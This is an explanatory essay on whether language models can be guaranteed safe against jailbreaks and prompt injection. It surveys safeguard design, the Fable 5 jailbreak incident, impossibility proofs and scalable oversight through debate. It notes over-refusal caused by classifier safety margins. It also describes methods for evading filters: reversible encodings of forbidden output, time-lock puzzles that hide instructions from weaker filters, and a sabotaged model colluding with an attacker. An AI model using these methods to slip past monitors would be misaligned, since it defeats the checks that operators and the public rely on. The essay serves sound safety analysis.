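# Can a deployed language model be guaranteed never to fail under adversarial prompting?

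## What a zero-failure guarantee would have to say

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models as chat assistants and as agents, which read files and web pages, run code and operate other software on a user's behalf. Developers publish policies on what their models must not help with, which typically includes writing malware. Users have still kept finding prompts that get models to give forbidden help, and developers have kept blocking them. Adversarial prompting is the deliberate search for such prompts.

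Whether the repairs could ever be finished depends on what it means for a deployed model to "never fail", however someone prompts it. The phrase can have at least four meanings, and some are far easier to meet than others.

### How developers guard a deployed model

No leading developer relies on a single safeguard. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the safeguards they expect a frontier company to use. One is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining forbidden requests. The company also uses safeguard classifiers, which are AI systems separate from the model. An input classifier reads each request and can reject it before the model answers. An output classifier reads the request and the response together and can block the response. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing the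 GPT-6 Astra model for release, reports that OpenAI has added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations for signs of cyber abuse.

Other safeguards act on accounts. In the plan Clymer and colleagues sketch, the developer verifies identities, suspends users who keep sending suspicious requests, bans those who persist, and reports the worst cases to the authorities after human review. Developers also look for patterns of misuse after the fact. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days partly for this purpose.

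Access limits restrict who can use which capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, for the public, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI likewise reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a group of testers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains why such limits are needed. A model judges whether a request is legitimate from text the user wrote, and someone pretending to be a pharmacist can write the same text as a real one.

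*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards into three groups: system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model; access safeguards, which keep some people from using it; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working as attacks change. Maintenance includes rewards for reported jailbreaks and rapid patching. This arrangement assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the Institute considers most of these safeguards largely infeasible, and users can train the model to stop refusing. A guarantee about the full set of safeguards can therefore only cover a model that the developer hosts.

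### Failures, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A failure is one response or action that the developer's stated policy forbids. Suppose a school runs a mathematics tutor whose only rule is to explain the method and never give the final answer. Each time the tutor gives the answer, it fails. If it does so whenever an exercise arrives in a format its training did not cover, those failures share a cause and form a failure mode. A jailbreak is a pupil's prompt, or series of prompts, that gets the tutor to give an answer its developer trained it to withhold. A universal jailbreak is one the pupil can reuse for most of the exercises in the book. Testers set the exact threshold, and some set it high. Clymer and colleagues require a recipe that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same response a model without safeguards would give.

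In a prompt injection, the attacker need not be the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model treats it as an instruction. This can happen because models receive instructions and data in one stream and only ever predict the next token. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to the same lack of separate channels. Agents can cause more harm because an attacker who redirects one can use its tools. David C thinks developers may never fully remove the risk.

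All these definitions depend on the policy, and people disagree about what a policy covers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied the result was a real jailbreak. For this reason, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) splits the defender's job into defining unsafe outputs and then enforcing that definition. If the definition omits a harmful output, an attacker can try to elicit it and even perfect enforcement will not help, so a guarantee covers only the failures its definition includes.

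### Four claims under one word

Let $X$ be the set of all inputs the system accepts, $f(x)$ its output on input $x$, and $F$ the set of forbidden outputs. "Guaranteed not to fail" can mean any of the following.

1. **Worst-case guarantee:** for every $x$ in $X$, $f(x)$ is not in $F$. No prompt of any length, language or format produces a failure.
2. **Restricted guarantee:** for every $x$ in a smaller, stated set $S$, $f(x)$ is not in $F$. The school could limit its tutor to 200 exercises chosen from a menu, with fixed explanations that a teacher has read.
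3. **Rate claim:** if $x$ comes from a stated distribution $P$, the probability that $f(x)$ lies in $F$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The distribution might be last month's ordinary traffic.
4. **Budget claim:** attackers with a stated budget of attempts, hours or money searched for an $x$ that produces a failure and did not find one.

Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so a model can handle a prompt correctly on one try and fail on another. For such a model, the worst-case guarantee requires a failure probability of exactly zero on every input. This matters when an attacker can retry, because repeated attempts raise the chance of triggering even an unlikely failure.

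The budget claim describes a search that has already happened. To use it as a forecast, the developer has to assume that real attackers will be no better than the testers. Clymer and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, requiring their testers to be more competent on average than the attackers, competitively resourced and well motivated. The attackers they consider are novices with less than $30,000, so their argument doesn't cover a well-funded group. Budgets can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

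One model can satisfy a rate claim and a budget claim and still break the worst-case guarantee. Kim and colleagues showed this with a deliberately trivial policy that the model must never output the word "purple". They trained three small open models to avoid the word and tested them on 285 new questions that invited it. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided it every time, which is as good a rate as a sample of that size can show. They then trained the models further on attack prompts that had worked. One of the resulting models again scored 100 percent, both on ordinary questions and on fresh attacks prepared against its predecessor. An automated search needed about 500 steps to break the predecessor and about 2,300 to break the new model, so a tester who stopped at 500 would probably have reported no failure in the new model. After the longer search, the new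 model avoided the word only 8.7 percent of the time, so the worst-case guarantee had been false all along.

These models were tiny by current standards, at about seven billion parameters, and the attackers could read their weights, which users of a hosted model cannot do. A plain filter that searched each output for the word did withstand attack, because a program can check for six letters exactly. Preventing a failure even in the worst case is feasible when a program can check for it exactly, but nobody has an exact check for "gives meaningful help with a cyberattack".

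Developers have since made their leading models much harder to attack, but this still falls short of a zero-failure guarantee. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, reports that the company, two governments and outside firms tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. This is strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand that much effort, but it covers only universal jailbreaks. In the same statement, Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually and concedes that narrower ones work against every safeguard in the industry. Computer Weekly reported that every system the AI Security Institute tested was vulnerable to some bypass.

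### Why a good average does not settle the matter

Engineers usually judge reliability by averages, and for most purposes this is right, because ordinary stresses such as wind on a bridge don't target the weakest part. An attacker deliberately searches for prompts that make the model fail, so a low average failure rate is weaker evidence of safety under adversarial prompting.

Suppose the school's tutor fails on one in a million of the questions pupils ordinarily ask. The school might never see a failure in a year of normal use. But a pupil who finds a failing question can ask it every evening and share it with the class, and for those pupils the failure rate is close to 100 percent. In the notation above, the developer measured the rate under $P$, while the attacker picks a distribution $Q$ that puts all its weight on inputs that fail. A small $\varepsilon$ under $P$ puts no useful limit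 on the rate under $Q$ when $P$ almost never produces those inputs.

Testing on attack prompts helps, but it cannot guarantee that a model will never fail, because the tests include only attacks that somebody already knows. Kim and colleagues state formally that a defence's success rate against any one attack is only an upper bound on its strength, because the defence has to hold against all attacks. A better attack can lower that bound, but no number of weak attacks can raise it. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement on a hard test, but OpenAI chose the test set, so the rate is not the chance that the next attacker will fail. The 8.5 percent of requests that Astra did not refuse is also not its failure rate in everyday use, which is presumably much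 lower because few users attempt a jailbreak.

### The model that refuses everything

A system can easily meet the worst-case guarantee by answering every prompt with "I don't know". Such a system is, as Kim and colleagues remark, perfectly safe and useless. It also satisfies the restricted guarantee, the rate claim for any $\varepsilon$ and the budget claim for any budget. A guarantee worth having must therefore also state how useful the system remains, for example that it gives a helpful answer to at least a share $u$ of the requests its policy allows. This part is hard to write because nobody has a simple measure of usefulness.

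Real products already give up some usefulness for safety. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this zone the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This leads to over-refusal, where the system declines requests that the policy would allow. Anthropic says it later adjusted the model's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

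The trade-off between safety and helpfulness is not fixed, however, because better training can improve both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. A safety guarantee still means little unless the developer also states how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The claim must also specify which attackers it covers and the date it applies to. The AI Security Institute asks developers to state first what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they assume, and then to reassess regularly. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, so the system in use differs slightly from the one that passed a test last month.

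### Removing one failure mode, and why people ask for zero

Fable 5 became a public test of the zero-failure idea within days of its release on 9 June 2026, when researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

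Anthropic announced the repair in the same post in which it called full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible". These statements are compatible because the repair addressed one known failure mode, which people could collect examples of, while full robustness would require preventing every failure mode, including those nobody has found. No one knows how many there are, so a developer who fixes ten cannot say what fraction of the work is done. Even the repaired failure mode still produced some failures, though Anthropic says those responses lack the detail an attacker would need.

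The case for demanding zero failures is that a single one might do serious harm. If the tutor gives away one answer in a thousand, the teacher won't mind much. But OpenAI says Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During one evaluation, it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. One successful jailbreak of such a model could matter more than a million correct refusals, and a low average failure rate would do little to reassure whoever runs the system under attack.

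The June order came close to applying a zero-failure standard. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its evidence is hard to dismiss. It tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The bypass was a failure under the policy, but it gave an attacker almost nothing new.

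Counting failures is therefore a poor way to measure danger, and developers have begun to grade them by severity. Anthropic drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, on which a jailbreak that helps an attacker no more than existing tools do scores zero. Kumari reports in *Explained* that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a first framework built on similar factors, open for comment until 21 December. A government could use such a scale to demand zero failures at the top level and tolerate some at the bottom. Clymer and colleagues have their developer argue that the expected harm from the model stays below a stated threshold, which allows some jailbreaks to succeed and does not require zero failures at any level.

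## Mathematical limits on guarantees that cover every prompt

A guarantee of zero failures is a worst-case guarantee, even if it covers only the most severe failures. Since 2023, several research groups have published proofs that nobody can give such a guarantee for a general-purpose language model. Each proof holds only for systems that fit its assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker. A developer who hears that safety is mathematically impossible can check which of those assumptions her system satisfies.

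### A model with a small share of bad behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) examines whether training that makes bad behaviour rare can also prevent any prompt from producing it. The paper treats a model as a probability distribution over text and scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's score is the average over the sentences it produces. A prompt can change that average, because the model continues whatever text it receives.

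Their central assumption is that the model's distribution $\mathbb{P}$ is a mixture of two components:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ is the badly behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is the well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $\mathbb{P}_-$ before any prompt. The two components reflect the training data. A model trained on both rude and polite text can produce either, and safety training makes rude text less likely without ruling it out.

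The theorem needs two further conditions. First, the bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. Second, the two components must stay distinguishable. This means that if we draw a text one sentence at a time from the bad component, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under $\mathbb{P}_-$ to its probability under $\mathbb{P}_+$ stays, on average, above a fixed positive number $\beta$.

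Under these conditions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that pushes the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, which is almost as bad as the bad component itself. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The result holds for any $\alpha$ above zero, however small.

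The proof uses Bayes' rule, much like guessing which of two authors, one good and one bad, wrote an anonymous letter. Before the first sentence, the odds on the bad author are $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$. Each sentence in that author's style multiplies the odds by about $e^{\beta}$, so after $n$ sentences they are roughly $\alpha e^{\beta n}$ to one. For any fixed $\alpha > 0$, enough of these sentences will raise the odds until the model continues in the bad author's style.

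If a developer cuts $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million, the term $\log(1/\alpha)$ only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. With $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the whole bound rises from 2.1 sentences to 3.5. Doubling the logarithmic term again would require cutting $\alpha$ to one in a trillion.

Some other common precautions do little better in this framework. If the developer draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the best one, the bracketed term grows by only $\log n$, so drawing a hundred answers adds less than one sentence to the bound at $\beta = 5$. A fixed instruction placed before every conversation raises the bound in proportion to the instruction's length. These are upper bounds, so a shorter prompt may also work.

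Wolf and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on Meta's Llama models, for behaviours such as agreeableness. Plausible values of $\log(1/\alpha)$ ranged from 18 to 30, which puts $\alpha$ between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and plausible values of $\beta$ ranged from 5 to 20. A Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters began misbehaving after about three sentences of adversarial prompting, close to what the fitted values predicted. These results come from small models from 2023 and don't carry over to the far more heavily trained and guarded systems of 2026. One finding that could still matter is that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before its safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

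The weakest part of the argument is the mixture. Any distribution can be split into two components, but the argument also makes the strong assumption that one component stays bad after every prompt. If refusal training taught a model to decline after exactly those prompts that would raise the bad component's odds, the model's average score would never fall, and the theorem itself would imply that no component meets its conditions. Whether a real model contains such a component is an empirical question, which Wolf and colleagues leave to future work. The mixture also treats a prompt as text the model might have written itself, whereas a chat model receives the user's words marked as the user's, and its developer trains it to respond to them differently.

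Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only a model with fixed weights and no filter around it. Wolf and colleagues point out that a cap on prompt length could in principle stop prompts from eliciting the bad behaviour. At their estimated values, though, the cap would have to be a few sentences, and few people would want to use an assistant with that limit.

### Filters that judge meaning

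If the model alone cannot provide the guarantee, adding a filter may not provide it either. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define a censorship mechanism as a function that passes permitted text unchanged and replaces all other text with something permitted, such as a refusal. Some filters check form, like the search for the word "purple" in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But most useful policies concern meaning, such as whether a text explains how to commit a crime, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can enforce these policies perfectly.

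Their first argument concerns programs. If a policy forbids malware, the filter must judge what code would do when run. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The reason is that, for any program A, one can write a program B that runs A first and misbehaves if and only if A finishes. A checker that always judged B correctly would also reveal whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for all programs.

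Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to deployed models. It concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, while real models have bounded inputs and outputs and run on finite computers. An algorithm can always answer a question about finitely many cases by checking each one. But that check is infeasible for anything as long as an ordinary program, and they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem remains hard in practice.

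A filter can also avoid undecidability by refusing when in doubt. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that judges every program correctly, but a filter can still pass only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way, rejecting some correct programs so that no program with a certain kind of error gets through. A language model with such a filter would refuse some harmless requests, and Rice's theorem doesn't determine how often.

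Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate result for bounded outputs, which are the kind real models produce. They assume that the model can rewrite its output by any reversible rule the user specifies, and that the user may have a rule the filter lacks. They also assume that forbidden content remains forbidden when rewritten, provided the recipient can reverse the rewriting. They conclude that a consistent filter must permit either every output or none.

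The proof assumes that some outputs are permitted and others are forbidden. An equal number of each can be paired off, and swapping each output for its partner is a reversible rule. Any permitted output in a pair could therefore be an encoded forbidden one. A filter that sees only the output cannot distinguish the two cases, so to block every forbidden output, encoded or not, it would have to block outputs that were assumed to be permitted.

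The result depends mostly on the assumption that a filter must block any output that might be harmful content in disguise. A developer who wants to keep expected harm low can instead estimate how likely a disguise is and let most outputs through. The result also covers only filters that see the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse methods that read a model's internal activations, such as those OpenAI uses for Astra, and they accept that the result does not apply to filters that read the prompt and output together, as the output classifiers in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues do. The assumption that models can follow rules for rewriting text has become more realistic. In 2023, models often made mistakes when following such rules. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run code to remove that obstacle, and agents now routinely run code.

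Even a filter that judged every single output perfectly could fail, because a user can combine permitted outputs to get forbidden content. For example, a pupil could ask the school's mathematics tutor for two intermediate results in separate conversations, neither of which is the answer to her exercise, and add them herself. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect this. Glukhov and colleagues argue that only a system that always gives the same reply would be immune, because even two permitted outputs are enough to spell out any message over a long enough series of answers.

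In its extreme form, this method extracts one bit per conversation. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 conversations, and a developer who monitors accounts could notice well before the end. Larger pieces need fewer conversations, but the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet, which doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text he wants to write. The danger is therefore greatest in fields where the pieces are hard to make and easy to assemble, and developers have to assess it field by field. Judging single outputs more accurately won't solve the problem. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on measures that cover more than one output, such as access controls and user monitoring.

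The one way to avoid these limits completely is to approve every input and output in advance. The model then becomes a large lookup table, like the school's tutor with its menu of 200 exercises. If the teacher also wants to know what pupils could piece together from any three exercises in a row, she has to consider eight million sequences. Glukhov and colleagues warn that checking all combinations could take an unreasonable amount of work even for a restricted system.

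### Filters with less computing time than the model

Undecidability results do not show how much computing a filter needs. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that use too little computing for their task. An input filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Its designers may query the model while they train the filter, but the filter cannot see the model's weights when in use. It must let harmless prompts through with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything. Most importantly, it must run significantly faster than the model. Filters in common use do, since one as large as the model would add cost and delay to every answer. The paper gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters and is much smaller than the leading models.

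The result depends on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. A sender can lock a message in such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set number of computing steps, $t$. The steps must be done in sequence, so extra processors don't help. Anyone with much less time than $t$ can learn nothing about the message from the puzzle. Cryptographers have proposed several constructions but, as with most of cryptography, haven't proved any of them secure without relying on unproven assumptions.

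The theorem is that if such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful outputs. No filter that runs significantly faster than that model can tell the two sources apart.

The proof relies on the many ways people can phrase harmless requests. The choice of phrasing is partly random, and the proof replaces that randomness with a locked message that looks random to anyone without enough time to unlock it. A fast filter therefore can't distinguish the resulting prompt from an ordinary one, while the model has enough time to unlock the message.

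Refusing when in doubt helps much less here than it did against Rice's theorem. If a filter cannot tell two kinds of prompt apart, it blocks both at nearly the same rate, so one that stopped 99 percent of the adversarial prompts would also stop about 99 percent of the harmless ones. Narrowing the permitted inputs does help, because they must vary enough to encode the hidden message. A pupil who picks one of 200 exercises supplies fewer than eight bits of information, too few to encode a useful puzzle.

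The theorem also establishes only that such a model exists, and the proof constructs one for the purpose. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the work, describes the model's behaviour as contrived and deliberately pathological. The 2026 paper answers this objection by supposing that an outside body with no access to the weights imposes the filter. That filter has to work for every model, so a single exception defeats it. This reply is good in the case of a regulator who hopes to certify one filter for the whole industry, but weaker for a developer protecting a single model that she trained and can inspect.

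The 2025 version has further theorems showing that even filters with far more computing time can be defeated. They cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a secret key the two share or a public key associated with the model. A sabotaged model could fit this assumption, but an ordinary jailbreak involves no such cooperation.

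The theorem requires the filter to run in fewer steps than the model. According to Ball and colleagues, the gap is usually $t$ steps for the model against $t^{c}$ for the filter, for some $c$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ were one half, filters limited to $10^{6}$ steps would fail against a model that used $10^{12}$. It is unclear whether the theorem covers a filter with a tenth of the model's computing time. The gap widens, though, if the model reasons at length before it answers and the filter reads each prompt only once.

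Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that for some models, a much weaker filter without access to the internals will fail. This is narrower than their conclusion that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability. The theorem doesn't show that every weaker filter fails on every model, or that equal resources would be enough. It also doesn't cover classifiers that read a model's activations, since these reuse computation the model has already done. The model constructed in the proof has to recover the hidden instruction before acting on it, so a monitor of its internals would have a chance of catching the instruction, though nobody has proved that it would succeed.

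Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters that holds even for filters with more computing time than the model. It relies on an unusual notion of harm, in which neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm, and computing it may take far longer than either can run. In the proof, the time needed to uncover the harm grows exponentially with the model's running time. This notion may suit damage that appears only once somebody acts on an answer, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. It fits misuse less well, because an attacker has to uncover the harmful content before using it, and a filter with as much time as the attacker could uncover it too.

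### Existence and the cost of search

All of these theorems are existence results, and Wolf and colleagues add that the failing prompt can be short. Neither result shows that an attacker can find such a prompt with a feasible amount of computation. Three sentences of 20 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, allow $10^{300}$ different prompts. Cryptography depends on the same distinction between existence and search. An attacker knows that a 128-bit key exists but cannot try all $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ candidates. Wolf and colleagues construct their prompts by sampling from the bad component, which they acknowledge nobody can access in real applications. They found a workable substitute in their experiments, but on a model whose weights they could download and retrain.

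Cryptographers have reasons to think that no method of breaking their schemes does much better than trying keys, because they tie the schemes to problems, such as factoring large numbers, that mathematicians have failed to solve quickly over decades. Nobody has a comparable argument for jailbreaks. Failing prompts are not scattered at random among the $10^{300}$, and an attacker can learn from each response where to look next. The automated search that broke the strongest model in the "purple" experiment was far from exhaustive. The existence theorems therefore do not limit how much work a developer can make the search require, and no theorem guarantees that the search takes much work for a general-purpose model. Developers can only measure the work required, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and that amount can fall suddenly when somebody thinks of a better method.

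Theoretical attacks can also become practical. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. Their 2026 paper reports that Fairoze and co-authors used the central idea of their theorem in 2025 to jailbreak several production models of the time. This is good evidence that a contrived proof can point attackers towards a real weakness, but it does not show that the theorem applies to those models. A developer can train against examples of a known method, whereas the theorem's prompts would defeat any fast filter, however much training it received.

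### Whether safe models have zero volume

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a single-author preprint, makes the much more sweeping claim that trying to make machine learning safe is a logical contradiction, and gives five mathematical arguments for this. The most striking is that safe networks have zero volume among all possible networks. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A set of points has zero volume in that space in the same way that a line on a dartboard has zero area, so a randomly thrown dart will almost surely miss it. Yao infers that training will almost never arrive at a safe network, and that random search would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ attempts for a network with a million weights.

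The published proof does not establish this. It uses a safety margin $M(w)$ that varies continuously with the weights $w$, and it defines a network as safe when $M(w) \geq \epsilon$. Its next step is the claim that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push a safe network below the threshold. That can be true when $M(w) = \epsilon$. But when $M(w) > \epsilon$, continuity implies that every network with weights close enough to $w$ is also safe. Those weights fill a small ball around $w$, which has positive volume.

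A one-weight example shows the error. Let $M(w) = w$ and set the threshold at 1. Every weight from 1 upwards is safe, so the safe set is infinitely long, and a network at $w = 2$ has to move by more than 1 before it becomes unsafe. The proof also has a second gap, because finding one unsafe network in every neighbourhood would not show that the safe networks have zero volume. That would require showing that unsafe networks keep a substantial share of the neighbourhood as it shrinks.

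Yao's own simulation also fits badly with the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below 1 percent. If safe policies had zero volume, a random sample would almost surely contain none. The simulation uses a looser definition of "safe" than the theorem, so it isn't a direct test, but it does suggest that policies with a low but non-zero failure rate can be uncommon but not vanishingly rare.

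Even a correct zero-volume theorem would be little help in judging practical risk, because developers do not choose weights at random. Networks that write fluent English are also extremely rare among all possible weight settings, yet training routinely produces them. A network close to a perfectly safe one might also be good enough. It could fail only once in a billion uses, but it would fall outside the perfectly safe set, just like a network that fails every time. Yao argues that the error rate society tolerates will keep shrinking as systems become more capable. That is plausible for catastrophic failures and is a reason to care about very low failure rates, but the volume of the perfectly safe set does not measure failure rates.

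The preprint's result on verification is sounder. Yao proves that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input of $m$ bits is coNP-complete. For such problems, a single counterexample is easy to confirm, but every known method of ruling out all counterexamples takes time that grows exponentially with $m$ in the hardest cases. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is unsafe exactly where the formula is false, so deciding whether the policy is safe everywhere means deciding whether the formula is always true, which is a classic hard problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites this result and a 2026 theorem by Agarwal, who shows that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program.

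Yao then applies the verification result well beyond its range. For inputs of $m$ bits, the proof covers only error thresholds below $2^{-m}$, which is less than one failing input among all the possible ones. Yao nevertheless says that a tolerance of one in a billion, of the kind people expect in aviation, falls squarely within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But $2^{-m}$ shrinks as inputs get longer, and at 30 bits, less than four characters of plain text, it is already below one in a billion. For inputs of that length or longer, the proof does not establish whether a developer can verify a one-in-a-billion failure rate, for instance by testing a large random sample.

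Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that capable systems search out edge cases, so good average behaviour is not very reassuring. This is right for prompts, because an attacker chooses them. But the hardness result concerns the worst case over models. It shows that some models are hard to verify, and a developer may choose one that is easier to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

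## What scalable oversight can promise as models grow more capable

Training might make failures very rare even if it cannot remove them all, but how rare depends partly on whether anyone can tell good behaviour from bad. A teacher can read a mathematics tutor's replies and see whether one gives the answer away, but few people could check a research paper that an agent produced overnight, let alone thousands of them. Scalable oversight means methods that help people, usually with AI assistance, judge work they could not reliably judge alone. Its supporters hope that people can keep judging the work of more capable models because the AI assistants will improve too.

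### From a judgment to a changed model

Oversight shapes a model's behaviour through training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI gives feedback on the model's responses based on written principles. For the school's tutor, one round of training could go as follows.

1. The developer gives the tutor an exercise, and the tutor writes two replies.
2. A second model reads both replies next to a written principle, such as "explain the method and never give the final answer", and picks the better one.
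3. The training program turns that choice into a reward, say +1 for the chosen reply and −1 for the other. In practice, the program often learns a scoring model from many such choices.
4. The program adjusts the tutor's weights to make the chosen reply more likely and the other less likely.

In its simplest form, the adjustment for a reply $y$ to an exercise $x$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

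where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $r$ for the reward and $\eta$ for a small step size. The last term is the direction in which changing the weights raises the probability of that reply fastest. The written principle does not appear in the formula. It affects the weights only through $r$, and only for exercises that came up in training.

Debate changes only the second step. One copy of the model gives an answer, another copy attacks it, and a person (or a model trained to imitate one) decides who won. The winner receives a positive reward and the loser an equal negative one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The two argue over smaller and smaller details until they disagree only about which version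 of a library the program uses, which a person can look up without reading the rest of the code.

With either method, training can go wrong in three ways. The judge may give a wrong reward, for example when it overlooks that the tutor's last worked step gives the answer away. The training exercises may leave out a case, such as geometry problems with diagrams. And the tutor may learn a rule that matches the rewards on the training exercises but not elsewhere. If it learned never to end a reply with a number, it would earn full rewards until an exercise had a word as its answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong reward "reward misspecification" and a wrongly learned rule "goal misgeneralisation".

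Better oversight mainly makes the judgments of a model's outputs during training more accurate. It does not add the prompts that training missed, and when several rules fit the rewards equally well, it does not determine which one the model learns. This limits its value against jailbreaks, because attackers look for prompts that training did not cover, and an ordinary reader can often recognise a forbidden answer without help. Oversight is more useful when bad outputs are hard to recognise, such as when a model has hidden a flaw in a long program.

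### What debate theory proves

Debate saves effort because it follows a single path through an argument. Suppose every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument is six levels deep. The full argument then has a million end points, but the debaters dispute only one subclaim at each level, and the judge checks only the last. If an honest debater can always see which subclaim is false, she can lead the judge to it.

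Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved a version of this intuition in 2018. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick (polynomial-time) checks reaches the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. Buhl and colleagues report that cross-examining the debaters extends the result to NEXP, a class at least as large. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the final small question right.

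Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit by splitting an easy question into subclaims so hard that her opponent cannot find the false one, even though both know that one is false. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments. A 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, but this loses most of debate's efficiency gains.

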